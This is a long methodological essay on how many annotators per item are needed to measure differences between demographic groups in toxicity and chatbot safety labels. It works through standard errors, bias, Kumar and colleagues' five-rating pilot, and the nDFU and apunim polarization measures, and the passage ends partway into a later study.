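# How many annotators per item are needed to measure disagreement between groups in safety labels

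## What is measured, and why few annotators make it unstable

A safety label records one person's judgment of whether a comment or chatbot reply is toxic, hateful or otherwise unsafe. Researchers and companies buy these labels in bulk, often from workers on crowdsourcing platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, and use them to train classifiers that filter online discussion and to check chatbot output. The people who label are called annotators, or "raters" in some papers. Each comment or reply they label is an item, and one annotator's label for one item is a rating.

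Items usually get three to five ratings, according to *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026), and dataset makers typically merge these into a single label. Merging works well enough when annotators differ only because some of them were careless, but it works badly when they differ because of who they are. When a statement may demean a particular group, members of that group are often best placed to judge the harm, but a majority vote can override their view if they make up a small part of the pool (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023, *When the Majority is Wrong*). The same paper cites earlier work in which merged labels were closer to the opinions of White annotators than to those of Black annotators, because typical pools contain too few Black annotators.

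There is little doubt that groups differ in how they label content. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) asked 17,280 people in the United States to rate social media comments. Other traits being equal, the odds of calling a comment toxic were 1.64 times as high for people who identified as LGBTQ+, 1.24 times as high for people aged 18 to 24 as for those aged 35 to 44, and 1.13 times as high for members of a racial or ethnic minority. There is much less agreement on how many annotators per item are needed to measure such differences, and published answers range from five to about a hundred. The answers vary partly because "disagreement" refers to several different quantities and partly because of sampling arithmetic.

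### One comment, two groups

N is the number of items and K is the number of annotators per item, so K × N is the total number of ratings, or the budget. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 104 annotators each rate the same 350 chatbot conversations, not counting 19 annotators they dropped for poor work, so K = 104, N = 350 and the budget is 36,400. Kumar and colleagues used many more items with fewer annotators for each (K = 5, N = 107,620).

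Suppose that, among all possible annotators, 60% of those aged fifty or over (group A) and 40% of those under fifty (group B) would call the invented comment "Nobody over sixty should run a company" toxic. The group gap on this comment is the difference between the two shares, pA − pB = 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.

Researchers cannot observe pA and pB directly. With K = 5, a researcher might have labels from three people in A and two in B. The observed share can then only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1 in A and 0, 1/2 or 1 in B, so the observed gap can never be exactly 0.2. Group A looks stricter about 65% of the time, group B wrongly looks stricter about 29% of the time, and the two groups tie about 6% of the time.

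Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026) observe in *Are we chasing ghosts?* that five annotators can be split between two groups no more evenly than three to two, and the split is often less even. In the survey by Kumar and colleagues, 16% of participants identified as LGBTQ+. If participants were assigned to comments at random, about 42% of comments would have had no LGBTQ+ annotator among their five, so the gap between LGBTQ+ and other annotators could not be computed for those comments. The simulations in *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) reproduce this unevenness of real datasets by also assigning annotators to items at random. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) avoided it in one of its two studies by assigning two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black annotators to every post.

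The invented comment has yes/no ratings, but most real surveys use a scale, which analysts commonly split in two. Kumar and colleagues counted "moderately toxic" or higher as toxic when they modelled group differences, and the odds above use that cutoff. Splitting the scale simplifies the arithmetic but loses some information, because a change from "slightly" to "moderately" toxic then counts as much as a change from one end of the scale to the other.

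### Four quantities that share a name

Imagine that someone did know the true shares, for four comments.

| Comment | pA | pB | Gap on the item | Disagreement inside each group, p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | +0.4 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | −0.4 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.09 |

The *gap on one item* matters to anyone deciding about that item, such as a moderator who wants to know whether the people a comment targets find it worse than everyone else. In the table, this gap ranges from −0.4 to +0.4.

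The *average signed gap* over the dataset is zero here because comments 1 and 2 cancel. It shows only whether one group is stricter overall. The odds that Kumar and colleagues report are of this kind, since they describe a comment drawn at random from the whole collection. Cancellation could also happen in real data. Sap and colleagues found that more conservative annotators rated anti-Black posts as less offensive (a correlation of −0.37 among 641 annotators) and posts in African American English as more toxic. A dataset with the right mixture of the two could show an average gap near zero even if conservatives and liberals disagreed about most of its posts.

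The *typical size of the gap* avoids this. It is the average of the gaps on each item after dropping the minus signs, which is 0.2 for the table. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos built a simulated pair of comments like 1 and 2 and concluded that researchers should never merge annotations across comments. That is right for pooling raw ratings, but researchers can still calculate a figure for each comment and then average those figures, as Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos's own metric does. The drawback is that each comment's figure depends on the few people who rated it.

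*Disagreement inside a group* is separate from disagreement between groups. Comment 3 has no group gap, yet its annotators disagree as much as yes/no ratings allow. *GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the two by computing one score for agreement among a group's own members and another for their agreement with everybody else. Both are versions of Krippendorff's alpha, which equals one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. In the DICES-350 data, Latine annotators scored 0.215 among themselves and 0.189 with the rest. The comparison matters because a low score with outsiders might only mean that the task is hard and agreement is low among all annotators.

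In their results, White annotators scored only 0.145 with one another, but White men alone scored 0.218 and White women 0.114. An average for "White annotators" therefore combines people with rather different rating habits. Whether a disagreement counts as within a group or between two groups depends on how the groups are defined, and two broad groups can have no gap between them even when there is a large gap between their subgroups.

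Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos use another score, nDFU (normalized distance from unimodality), which is 0 when a set of ratings has a single peak and 1 when it has two or more equal, separated peaks. In one of their simulated examples, the ratings of a misogynistic comment score 0.62 overall, 0.10 among women and 0.37 among men, so the men are still somewhat split among themselves. The score requires at least three annotators per group, so five annotators are too few to score two groups.

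### The standard error of a group gap

If a researcher repeated a study many times with different annotators from the same population, the observed gap would scatter around the true one. The variance of that scatter is the sampling variance, and its square root is the standard error. For a gap between two shares, LibreTexts' *Difference of two proportions* gives the usual formula:

SE = √( pA(1 − pA)/nA + pB(1 − pB)/nB )

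Here nA and nB are the numbers of annotators from each group who rated the item.

The term p(1 − p), which also appears in the last column of the table above, is the variance of a single yes/no rating. If "toxic" is coded as 1 and "not toxic" as 0, a share p of the ratings lies at distance 1 − p from the average and a share 1 − p lies at distance p. The average squared distance is therefore p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). This variance peaks at 0.25 when a group is evenly divided and falls to zero when its members are unanimous, so disagreement within the groups is what makes the gap between them hard to measure.

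Each part is divided by n because the mean of n independent ratings has one nth of the variance of a single rating. The two parts are added, even though the gap is a subtraction, because a chance error in either group's share shifts the gap by the size of that error, and independent errors don't tend to cancel out. The square root returns the result to the scale of the shares.

| Annotators from A and B | SE, both shares 0.5 | 95% margin, both shares 0.5 | SE, both shares 0.1 |
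|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 0.50 | ±0.98 | 0.30 |
| 3 and 2 | 0.46 | ±0.89 | 0.27 |
| 10 and 10 | 0.22 | ±0.44 | 0.13 |
| 50 and 50 | 0.10 | ±0.20 | 0.06 |
| 193 and 193 | 0.05 | ±0.10 | 0.03 |

The 95% margin is 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. With three annotators from one group and two from the other, it covers most of the range from −1 to 1, so the observed gap is very weak evidence of the true one. With fifty per group, the margin is still about as wide as the 0.2 gap in the invented example. A margin of 0.1 on a single evenly divided item requires 193 people per group, or 386 altogether, because solving 1.96 × √(0.5/n) = 0.1 gives n = 192.08. No dataset in this literature has close to that many. DICES-350 has 23 Black and 25 White annotators, which gives a margin of about 0.28 on an evenly divided conversation.

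Comments that nearly everyone agrees on need fewer annotators, as the last column shows. But studies of disagreement are usually about the divided comments, which Kumar and colleagues deliberately oversampled.

The standard error of the gap between two groups depends mainly on the size of the smaller group, so the total number of annotators, K, is a poor guide to precision unless we also know how they are divided. If each group is evenly split on the label, twenty annotators divided ten and ten give a standard error of 0.22, while the same twenty divided eighteen and two give 0.37. Adding more people to the larger group then barely helps, because the two annotators in the smaller group contribute 0.25/2 to the variance by themselves, and this keeps the standard error above 0.35 however many others join.

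According to LibreTexts, the ratings must be independent to use a normal curve here, and each group should contain at least ten "yes" and ten "no" ratings. An evenly divided group needs about twenty people to meet the second condition, and a group in which one in ten says yes needs about a hundred. A group of two or three cannot meet it. The standard errors in the table's top rows are still correct for independent ratings, but the margins beside them are only rough.

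Nobody knows the true shares, so analysts put the observed ones into the formula, which can mislead when the groups of annotators are tiny. Suppose all three annotators from A say "toxic" and both from B say "not toxic". The formula then returns a standard error of zero, as if the groups' views were known exactly. Yet even if opinion in both groups is evenly divided, the three annotators from A will agree with each other, and so will the two from B, one time in eight.

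### Variance, bias and unrepresentative samples

The errors described so far come from sampling variance. The observed gap on an item is often far from the true gap, but its average over many repetitions equals the true gap, even with one annotator per group. This kind of error shrinks with more annotators. For the average signed gap, it also shrinks with more items, which is the reason to pool items and estimate a group difference from many of them together. If a new set of three annotators from one group and two from the other rated each of 100 evenly divided comments, the standard error of the average gap would be 0.046, a tenth of the figure for a single item.

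The word "fresh" matters there because, in the dataset of Kumar and colleagues, the same five people rated every comment in a batch of twenty, and someone who is lenient on the first comment will probably be lenient on the twentieth. Twenty ratings from one person therefore give less information than one rating from each of twenty people. Pandita and colleagues criticise earlier work on annotator numbers for treating each item's ratings as independent of all the others, and show that this makes results look more certain than they are.

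Bias is a different fault, in which an estimate is wrong on average over repeated studies. Estimates of the typical size of the gap are badly biased. Suppose two groups have identical views and split evenly on every comment, so that the true gap is always zero. With three annotators from one group and two from the other, the observed gap is almost never zero, and because its size ignores which group scored higher, positive and negative gaps don't cancel in the average. The average observed size is 0.375. It falls to about 0.18 with ten annotators per group and about 0.08 with fifty. Adding more comments does not reduce the bias, so a study of a hundred thousand comments with the same three-to-two split would still give an average very close to 0.375.

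Disagreement within a group, by contrast, is underestimated when there are few annotators. Computing p(1 − p) from the observed share among a group's n annotators gives, on average, only (n − 1)/n of the true value. That is half the true value with two annotators and two thirds with three. With one annotator, the estimate is always zero. Multiplying by n/(n − 1) corrects the bias when n is at least two.

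Adding annotators corrects both of these biases, but not unrepresentative recruitment, where the people who sign up differ from the population the researcher wants to describe. Kumar and colleagues recruited Mechanical Turk workers with an approval rating of at least 95%. Of their participants, 40% were liberal, 27% were conservative, and 3% were 65 or older. They acknowledge that the sample does not match the US Census, but say their model controls for each demographic group, so over- or undersampling a group should not change its estimate. These controls account for the mix of groups, but they do not help if older Mechanical Turk workers judge comments differently from other people their age. In that case, recruiting a thousand more people from the same source would narrow the margin of error but leave the estimate biased. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *How Many Ratings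 per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* that their own method estimates the likelihood of sampling error and does not account for unrepresentative data.

The published answers to "how many annotators" address different quantities and errors. Kumar and colleagues chose five per comment because, in a pilot, the average toxicity score of most comments had settled by the fifth rating. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos put the figure at no more than twenty, because adding more made their estimates of polarization only slightly more reliable. Homan and colleagues call for dozens, and in some settings as many as a hundred, to tell reliably which of two AI models better matches human ratings. Aroyo and colleagues had over a hundred annotators from demographically balanced groups all rate every conversation, and pooled the ratings over items.

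## The case for five annotators per item

The practice of buying three to five labels per item is older than research on group differences in safety labels. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) traces it to *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (Snow, O'Connor and colleagues, 2008). At that time, experts produced much of the labelled text used to train language software, and Snow and colleagues wanted to know whether Mechanical Turk workers could do the job for less.

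Snow and colleagues collected ten labels per item on five tasks. In the one they studied most closely, workers scored 100 news headlines for six emotions and for how positive or negative the headline was overall. The researchers averaged the scores of every possible subset of one to ten workers and checked how closely each average correlated with the scores of a panel of experts. Across the seven scores, it took four workers on average to match one expert. Two workers were enough for anger, but surprise took nine, and ten were not enough for fear. They also trained a simple emotion predictor on the labels. For five of the seven scores, it did better when trained on one worker's label per headline than on one expert's.

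This research treats the experts' answer as correct and any other answer as an error. Snow and colleagues proposed weighting each worker's vote by past agreement with experts, so that someone who usually contradicts them gets a negative weight. That is reasonable for deciding whether one sentence follows from another, but in safety labelling it could penalise a whole group for having a different standard. The figure of four was also never meant as an estimate of how many people are needed to compare one kind of worker with another. Researchers applied the custom to evaluation anyway, and Korn and Welty (2026) report in *Building better AI benchmarks* that most still use one to five annotators per item.

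### More items for the same money

A good argument for using few annotators per item is that, on a fixed budget, each extra rating of one item means one fewer rating of another. Kumar and colleagues paid participants $1 to rate twenty comments, or about five cents a rating. At that price, five ratings on each of their 107,620 comments cost about $27,000 before platform fees. Twenty per comment would have cost about $108,000, and 104 per comment, as in DICES-350, about $560,000. The same $27,000 budget would have covered 26,905 comments at twenty ratings each, or 5,174 at 104 each.

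They wanted the larger number of comments so that they could test existing classifiers, chiefly Perspective, a Google tool that scores from 0 to 1 how likely readers are to find a comment toxic. Collecting enough toxic comments through random sampling would have been too expensive, so they drew comments from ten bands of Perspective's score. They later measured Perspective's accuracy in each band. The smallest bands each held 5% of the dataset, or about 5,400 comments with five ratings per comment. With 104 ratings per comment, the same total number of ratings would have covered only about 260 comments in each of those bands.

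Research on training classifiers gives this argument some support. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan and Lipton, 2017) showed theoretically that labelling many examples once beats labelling fewer examples several times if the workers are good enough. *Clean or Annotate* (2021) compares ways of using 12,000 annotations, such as labelling 12,000 examples once or 4,000 examples three times. According to the literature review in *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024), the single labels did better for fine-tuning modern language models with realistic amounts of labelling error. The review cites Sheng and colleagues (2008) as an exception, since they found that repeated labels did better for some decision trees when the labels were very noisy.

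Dorner and Hardt prove that, with a large enough budget, the best way to find the more accurate of two yes/no classifiers is almost always to buy one label per item. Suppose each label is right 80% of the time. A majority vote of three is right 89.6% of the time, which makes the expected difference between the classifiers' scores 1.32 times as large. Spending the same money on single labels for three times as many items cuts the random error by a factor of √3, or about 1.73, which is a larger improvement.

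"Right", however, means whatever a majority of all crowdworkers would say. If a minority group consistently dissents, its labels count as errors, and Dorner and Hardt describe research on disagreement as orthogonal to theirs. The budget argument, taken alone, also leads to one annotator per item rather than five. Disagreement on an item would then be impossible to see, so there has to be another reason for a larger K.

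### How Kumar and colleagues arrived at five

Kumar and colleagues needed enough ratings per comment to measure how much people disagree, but they also wanted to cover as many comments as possible. They ran a pilot to find a compromise.

In the pilot, 100 participants rated a hand-picked set of 200 comments on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". Ten different people rated each comment. For each comment, the researchers calculated the share of annotators who chose "moderately toxic" or higher. They then went through the ratings one at a time and counted the comment as converged when the running share came within 10% of the ten-rating share, noting how many ratings this took.

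After two ratings, 37% of the comments had converged, and after five, 78% had. Kumar and colleagues settled on five because every rating cost money and they judged that each further participant added only a marginal improvement. They later suggested that five ratings per comment could serve as a best practice for labelling toxic content. They cautioned that a merged label will not suit every demographic group and that they had recruited only from Mechanical Turk.

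### Ten ratings as their own yardstick

This test is flawed because the ten-rating share includes the ratings being tested. Every comment must therefore converge by the tenth rating, even if ten other people would have given a very different share.

A short derivation shows how much this matters. Call the variance of a single rating s², which is p(1 − p) for yes/no ratings, and assume that the annotators' ratings are independent. The mean of all ten ratings is a weighted average of the first n and the remaining 10 − n:

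mean of ten = (n/10) × (mean of first n) + ((10 − n)/10) × (mean of the rest)

Subtracting this from the mean of the first n gives

difference = ((10 − n)/10) × (mean of first n − mean of the rest)

The two means on the right involve different people, so their variances add up to s²/n + s²/(10 − n). Multiplying by the square of (10 − n)/10 and simplifying leaves

variance of the difference = s² (1/n − 1/10)

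The error that matters is the estimate's distance from the share in the whole population of possible annotators, and its variance is s²/n. The pilot measures distance from the ten-rating mean instead, which gives a variance smaller by s²/10, the variance of that mean. At n = 5 this difference is half the total, so the pilot's comparison misses half of the sampling variance. The table gives the standard deviations for a comment on which the population is evenly divided.

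| Ratings so far | Distance from the ten-rating share | Distance from the population share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| 8 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.16 |

Survey statisticians use the same formula when they sample from a small, closed population, such as the ten members of a committee. It would be right here if those ten Mechanical Turk workers were the only people whose opinions mattered.

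The test is also rather lenient at five ratings, because the difference between the first five and all ten is only half the difference between the first five and the last five. If "within 10%" means within ten percentage points, a comment passes at its fifth rating whenever the two halves differ by no more than twenty points, or one vote. For example, a comment with three "toxic" ratings in the first five and two in the last five would pass.

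A pass rate near 78% is compatible with five ratings being off by more than ten points on most comments. If the true shares of the pilot comments were spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 77% of the comments would pass at the fifth rating, but only about 44% would have a five-rating share within ten points of the true one. This is an illustration and not a reconstruction of the pilot. Under the same assumption, the pass rate at two ratings would be 47%, while Kumar and colleagues found 37%.

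The pass rate also depends on which comments go into the pilot. A comment that nobody finds toxic converges at the first rating, while comments that divide raters evenly take the longest. The final dataset was designed to include many comments that divide raters, so the 200 hand-picked pilot comments are a reliable guide to it only if they divided raters about as much.

The standard error on an evenly divided comment falls smoothly as annotators are added, by 0.026 with the fifth and 0.019 with the sixth, so there is no inflection point at five, although Kumar and colleagues describe one there. How many annotators to use depends on how much error a researcher can tolerate, which the curve does not show.

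The pilot could easily have used a better reference by comparing the first five ratings with the last five. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos, writing about a different comparison, warn against comparing a group of ratings with a larger set that contains it, and note that the standard practice is to use the remaining ratings instead. On an evenly divided comment, the difference between the two halves has a standard deviation of 0.32. Because both halves are noisy, this must be divided by √2, which gives the correct 0.22. *How many raters do I need?* (DeBruine and Jones, 2018) instead checks small samples of ratings, of things like facial attractiveness, against averages from very large samples. With a hundred ratings in the reference, the missing term shrinks from s²/10 to s²/100. Snow and colleagues also avoided the problem, because their experts were not among the workers they were testing.

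### A stable score can hide a group gap

Kumar and colleagues tested only whether the overall share had settled. Suppose five women and five men rate two comments, and each comment gets five "toxic" ratings. On the first comment, all five come from women. On the second, three come from women and two from men. With the annotators in random order, the two comments are equally likely to pass the convergence test at any point, even though the gap between women and men is as large as possible on the first comment and small on the second.

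The gap is also harder to estimate than the overall share. If K annotators split evenly into two groups that are about equally divided internally, the gap has variance 4s²/K, while the overall share has variance s²/K. Measuring the gap as precisely therefore takes four times as many annotators. For an evenly divided comment, five annotators give a standard error of 0.22 for the overall share. Getting the same standard error for the gap takes twenty annotators, ten from each group.

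The pilot could not have tested differences between groups for most of the traits in the survey. In the main survey, 16% of participants identified as LGBTQ+. If the pilot's participants were similar, about half of its 200 comments had at most one LGBTQ+ annotator among their ten.

Measuring divergence was one of the two goals, but even overall disagreement, ignoring groups, was not tested. Five ratings often miss a minority view. If one person in ten would call a comment toxic, five annotators will unanimously call it not toxic 59% of the time. In the full dataset, all five annotators gave the same rating to 15% of comments. More annotators could have lowered that percentage but not raised it.

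### What five ratings were for

Kumar and colleagues drew their findings about groups from a regression on all of their roughly 538,000 ratings, and never relied on five ratings to estimate a group gap on a single comment. For an estimate averaged over many comments, the number of ratings from each group matters much more than the number on each comment. Doubling the ratings per comment and halving the number of comments would have left each group with about as many ratings, but the results would have depended more on which comments were chosen. Five ratings per comment therefore suited their purpose, and the criticism applies mainly to anyone who treats five as enough to measure the gap on each comment.

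The same defence would work for one rating per comment, though. Kumar and colleagues began with a pool of 549,058 comments, and their budget would have covered one rating for almost all of them. But they would then have had no verdict on individual comments, which they needed to judge the classifiers. They counted a comment as toxic if its median rating was "moderately toxic" or higher, which means at least three of the five annotators rated it that high.

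Five annotators identify the majority view fairly well when opinion is lopsided. If 90% of people would call a comment toxic, a panel of five reaches the opposite verdict less than 1% of the time. If 60% would, the panel is wrong 32% of the time, and tripling it to fifteen only lowers that to 21%. A researcher who mainly wants merged labels can reasonably decide that the improvement isn't worth three times the money.

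## The case for twenty annotators per item

Kumar and colleagues tested how many annotators it takes for a comment's overall toxicity share to settle. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos asked how many it takes to tell whether a trait such as gender or race accounts for the polarization in a set of comments, and concluded that twenty per comment are enough. That figure depends on nDFU, a score that measures how polarized a set of ratings is, and apunim, which relates that polarization to a group of annotators.

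### nDFU on small histograms

Pavlopoulos and Likas (2024), in *Polarized Opinion Detection Improves the Detection of Toxic Language*, proposed nDFU as a measure of how far a set of ratings departs from having a single peak. On a five-point scale, let f₁ to f₅ be the shares of ratings at each point, and let m be the point with the largest share. If the histogram has only one peak, its bars never get taller as one moves away from m. The score looks for places where they do:

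dᵢ = fᵢ − fᵢ₋₁ for points above m

dᵢ = fᵢ − fᵢ₊₁ for points below m

nDFU = (the largest dᵢ, or 0 if none is positive) / fₘ

The published algorithm starts its search below m at the second point of the scale. This looks like a misprint, because a comment that 40% of people rate 1 and 60% rate 5 would then score 0.

| Ratings | Shares at points 1 to 5 | Tallest bar | Largest rise | nDFU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
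| Ten: four 1s, two 2s, one 3, three 4s | 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0 | 0.4 | 0.2, from point 3 to point 4 | 0.5 |
| Three: 1, 3 and 5 | 1/3, 0, 1/3, 0, 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3, from point 2 to point 3 | 1 |

Three people who choose 1, 3 and 5 therefore get the maximum score, the same as a thousand people split evenly between 1 and 5. This can easily happen by chance. Suppose that 10% of all possible annotators would rate a comment 1, 20% would rate it 2, 40% would rate it 3, 20% would rate it 4 and 10% would rate it 5. The ratings have a single peak at 3, so the true nDFU is 0. Three annotators drawn at random would still produce an nDFU of 1 about 19% of the time and 0.5 another 21%.

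The score can also understate polarization because it counts only the largest single step. *Usage Examples*, part of the documentation for Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos's apunim software, includes 1,000 simulated values that form two equal, well-separated clusters. They score only 0.60 when sorted into ten bins, since the second peak rises over more than one bin.

nDFU is useful only for groups with at least three annotators per item. A single rating always scores 0, and two ratings score 1 if they are at least two points apart on the scale and 0 otherwise. With three ratings, one view can outnumber another, and the score can also be 0.5, when two people agree and the third is at least two points away. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos report excluding a group only if no polarized comment had more than one annotator from it, so their results may include scores based on only two ratings.

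Pavlopoulos and Likas concluded that nDFU can detect polarization from ten or fewer annotations, but their test doesn't show how well nDFU works with so few. Sixty researchers who study polarization had judged how polarized fifteen histograms looked, and nDFU had a correlation of 0.90 with their average judgment. The correlation stayed high, though less stable, when Pavlopoulos and Likas used the judgments of fewer researchers, down to three. However, they varied only the number of researchers judging the histograms, and nDFU was always computed from the same fifteen histograms.

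Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, warn that traditional statistics for detecting two peaks become unstable at around five annotators per item. They propose an "opposition index" for such data:

index = 2 × (the smaller of the low and high shares) × (1 − the middle share)

On a five-point scale, the index counts the bottom two points as low and the top two as high. The ratings 1, 3 and 5 then score 0.44 instead of 1, which seems more sensible. However, the index does not measure whether ratings have two peaks. The single-peaked comment described above has a true index of 0.36 because 30% of people are at each end of the scale, even though the middle is the most popular choice. The index also doesn't solve the problem of small samples, since two annotators who choose 1 and 5 still produce the maximum score.

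### From nDFU to apunim

Pavlopoulos and Likas proposed a rule for telling polarization between groups from polarization within them. An annotator trait explains a comment's polarization if the nDFU is above zero for all the ratings together but exactly zero for each group's ratings. One comment that met the rule called homosexuality a deviation from normal behaviour. LGBTQ annotators considered it toxic and a control group did not.

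Small groups meet this rule too easily, because a group of one always scores zero. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos therefore compare each group with random groups of the same size. Their measure, apunim, works as follows:

1. Keep only the comments whose ratings are polarized overall. Their experiments used a minimum nDFU of 0.2.
2. On each of these comments, calculate the nDFU of the group's own ratings, and average the results. Call this P_obs.
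3. On each comment, split the annotators at random into groups of the same sizes as the real ones, and calculate the nDFU of the random groups. Repeat this 100 times and average over splits and comments. Call this P_rand.
4. Calculate apunim = (P_obs − P_rand) / (1 − P_rand).

The subtraction in the last step removes the polarization that a group of that size would show anyway. The division expresses the remainder as a fraction of its largest possible value, since P_obs cannot exceed 1.

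Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos first tried to test whether apunim differs from zero, but it almost always did, possibly because some polarization has nothing to do with any group. They now calculate the same score for each random split and use a t-test to compare the real group's score with the random scores. According to apunim's *Module Documentation*, the software also corrects the p-values for the number of groups tested.

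### What a positive value means

Under the formula, apunim is positive when P_obs is larger than P_rand, meaning the group's members are more divided among themselves than random groups of the same size. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos interpret the sign the other way round, taking a positive value to mean that the group agrees internally and disagrees with everyone else, and a negative value to mean that it is split internally.

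An example in the software's documentation helps to settle which is right. Groups A and B each supply three ratings for two comments.

| | Group A | Group B | Average nDFU of three ratings drawn from the six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment 1 | 1, 1, 2 | 5, 5, 4 | 0.75 |
| Comment 2 | 2, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 5 | 0.55 |

The groups oppose each other on both comments, and each group's own ratings have a single peak, so P_obs is 0 for both. The last column averages over all twenty ways of drawing three ratings from six. P_rand is therefore 0.65, and the formula gives −0.65/0.35, or about −1.86, for both groups. The documentation lists outputs of −1.35 for A and −1.78 for B. The two groups are mirror images, so the difference between the listed outputs comes from the random splits.

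Both outputs are negative, which is consistent with the formula but not with the paper's interpretation. They are also below −1, although Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos give the range as −1 to 1. The formula has no lower limit. When P_obs is zero, its value is below −1 whenever P_rand exceeds 0.5, and it keeps falling as P_rand approaches 1.

Later releases do not seem to have resolved the contradiction. The two versions of the paper used releases 1.0.1 and 1.0.2 of the software. The Python Package Index page, *Apunim*, lists release 1.0.6 and mentions no change of sign, while the module documentation still describes positive values as increased polarization due to group differences. The formula and the worked output agree, so it is safer to read a positive value as meaning that a group is more divided than chance, and a negative value as meaning that it is more united. That reading would reverse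 several of the paper's conclusions, such as the claim that very religious annotators agree with one another about toxicity but disagree with the rest.

The p-values in the example are 0.11 for A and 0.13 for B. With only two comments and three annotators from each group, even complete opposition between the groups is not significant at the usual 0.05 level. The documentation nevertheless describes the test as relatively robust with few annotations per comment.

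These p-values also indicate that the software's t-test correctly compares the group with the spread of the random values, not just with their average. A test against the average alone would eventually find every group significant, because the average becomes more precise with every extra split. With 100 splits and a difference this large, that test would have given p-values near zero.

### The resampling experiment

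To find out how many annotators their method requires, Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos drew random samples of annotators for each comment in four datasets (Kumar and colleagues', Sap and colleagues', DICES-350 and DICES-990). They started with samples of three and increased the size one annotator at a time. At each size they drew thirty samples, calculated P_obs for each, and took the standard deviation of the thirty values, which does not depend on the sign of apunim.

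They drew the samples with replacement, so the same annotator could appear more than once. This avoids the main flaw in the pilot by Kumar and colleagues, where an estimate that used all ten ratings had to match the value it was compared against. Here the estimates still vary somewhat even when a sample is as large as the pool, because each sample repeats some annotators and leaves out others.

The standard deviation fell quickly at first and then more slowly as annotators were added. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos judged that adding more after about twenty made only a trivial difference. They did not say how small the standard deviation had to be, so their figure depends on where the curve looks flat, as does Kumar and colleagues' figure of five. If the error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, as most standard errors do, going from three annotators to twenty cuts it by 61%, and halving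 the remaining error takes eighty annotators.

A flat curve also does not rule out bias. The table shows exactly how nDFU behaves for a comment that half of all possible annotators would rate 1 and the other half would rate 5, so its true nDFU is 1.

| Annotators | Average nDFU | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.86 | 0.10 |

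The average is too low because few samples split exactly in half, and any other split scores less than 1. For example, twelve ratings of 1 and eight of 5 score 8/12, or 0.67. With twenty annotators, the score is still 0.28 too low on average. The standard deviation is a poor guide to this error because it is lower with three annotators than with ten, even though three give a much worse estimate. On such a comment, going from twenty annotators to a hundred still roughly halves both the bias and the standard deviation.

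For the single-peaked comment described earlier, small samples instead overestimate polarization. Its true polarization score is 0, but the score averages 0.30 with three annotators and 0.20 with five. A comment that splits the population into two extreme camps averages 0.38 with three annotators, so the two comments would be very hard to tell apart.

Apunim removes part of this bias by subtracting the scores of random groups of the same size. If group membership is unrelated to the ratings, the scores of the real and random groups are inflated equally and their difference averages zero. But the correction fails when the groups differ. If everyone in one group rates every comment 1 and everyone in the other rates it 5, the formula gives an average over all possible splits of −0.82 with three annotators per group and −2.76 with ten. The groups' opinions are the same in both cases, so the size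 of apunim depends partly on the number of annotators.

### Twenty annotators, but from which data and which groups?

Only the DICES datasets have enough annotators per item to show what happens around twenty. Comments in the other two datasets have about five or six ratings each, so their curves end well before that point. DICES-350 has 123 annotators per conversation, including 19 whom its makers later dropped, and DICES-990 has between 70 and 76. The paper's overview table swaps these two figures and lists ratings as comments. The 43,050 "comments" it gives for DICES-990 are the 350 conversations in DICES-350 multiplied by 123 annotators.

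Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos used only the DICES ratings that concern racism and report that most of these conversations are not polarized, probably because the chatbots had already been trained to avoid racist speech. Small samples vary little when nearly everyone gives the same answer. If 97% of people choose one answer, for example, three random annotators are unanimous 91% of the time. The curves that extend to twenty annotators and beyond therefore come mainly from conversations that are not polarized, while the datasets with many polarized comments have too few annotators to show whether twenty would be enough. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos also note that the standard deviation differs between datasets at the same number of annotators, broadly in line with how polarized the datasets are.

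Twenty is also the total per comment, so two equal groups would have ten annotators each and a small group would have far fewer. In DICES-350, 23 of the 104 retained annotators are Black. A study that drew twenty people at random from a pool like that would get between four and five Black annotators on average, and fewer than three about 15% of the time. In a pool like that of Kumar and colleagues, where 16% identified as LGBTQ+, about 36% of comments would have fewer than three LGBTQ+ annotators. Getting twenty LGBTQ+ annotators from that pool would take about 125 people per comment on average.

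Independent evidence supports about twenty annotators per item as a reasonable minimum for a related task. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) used a dataset of 3,113 sentence pairs in which 100 annotators per pair judged whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli trained language models on the share of annotators who chose each answer, calculated from samples of 3, 5, 10, 20, 50 or all 100 annotators, and tested the models on pairs left out of training.

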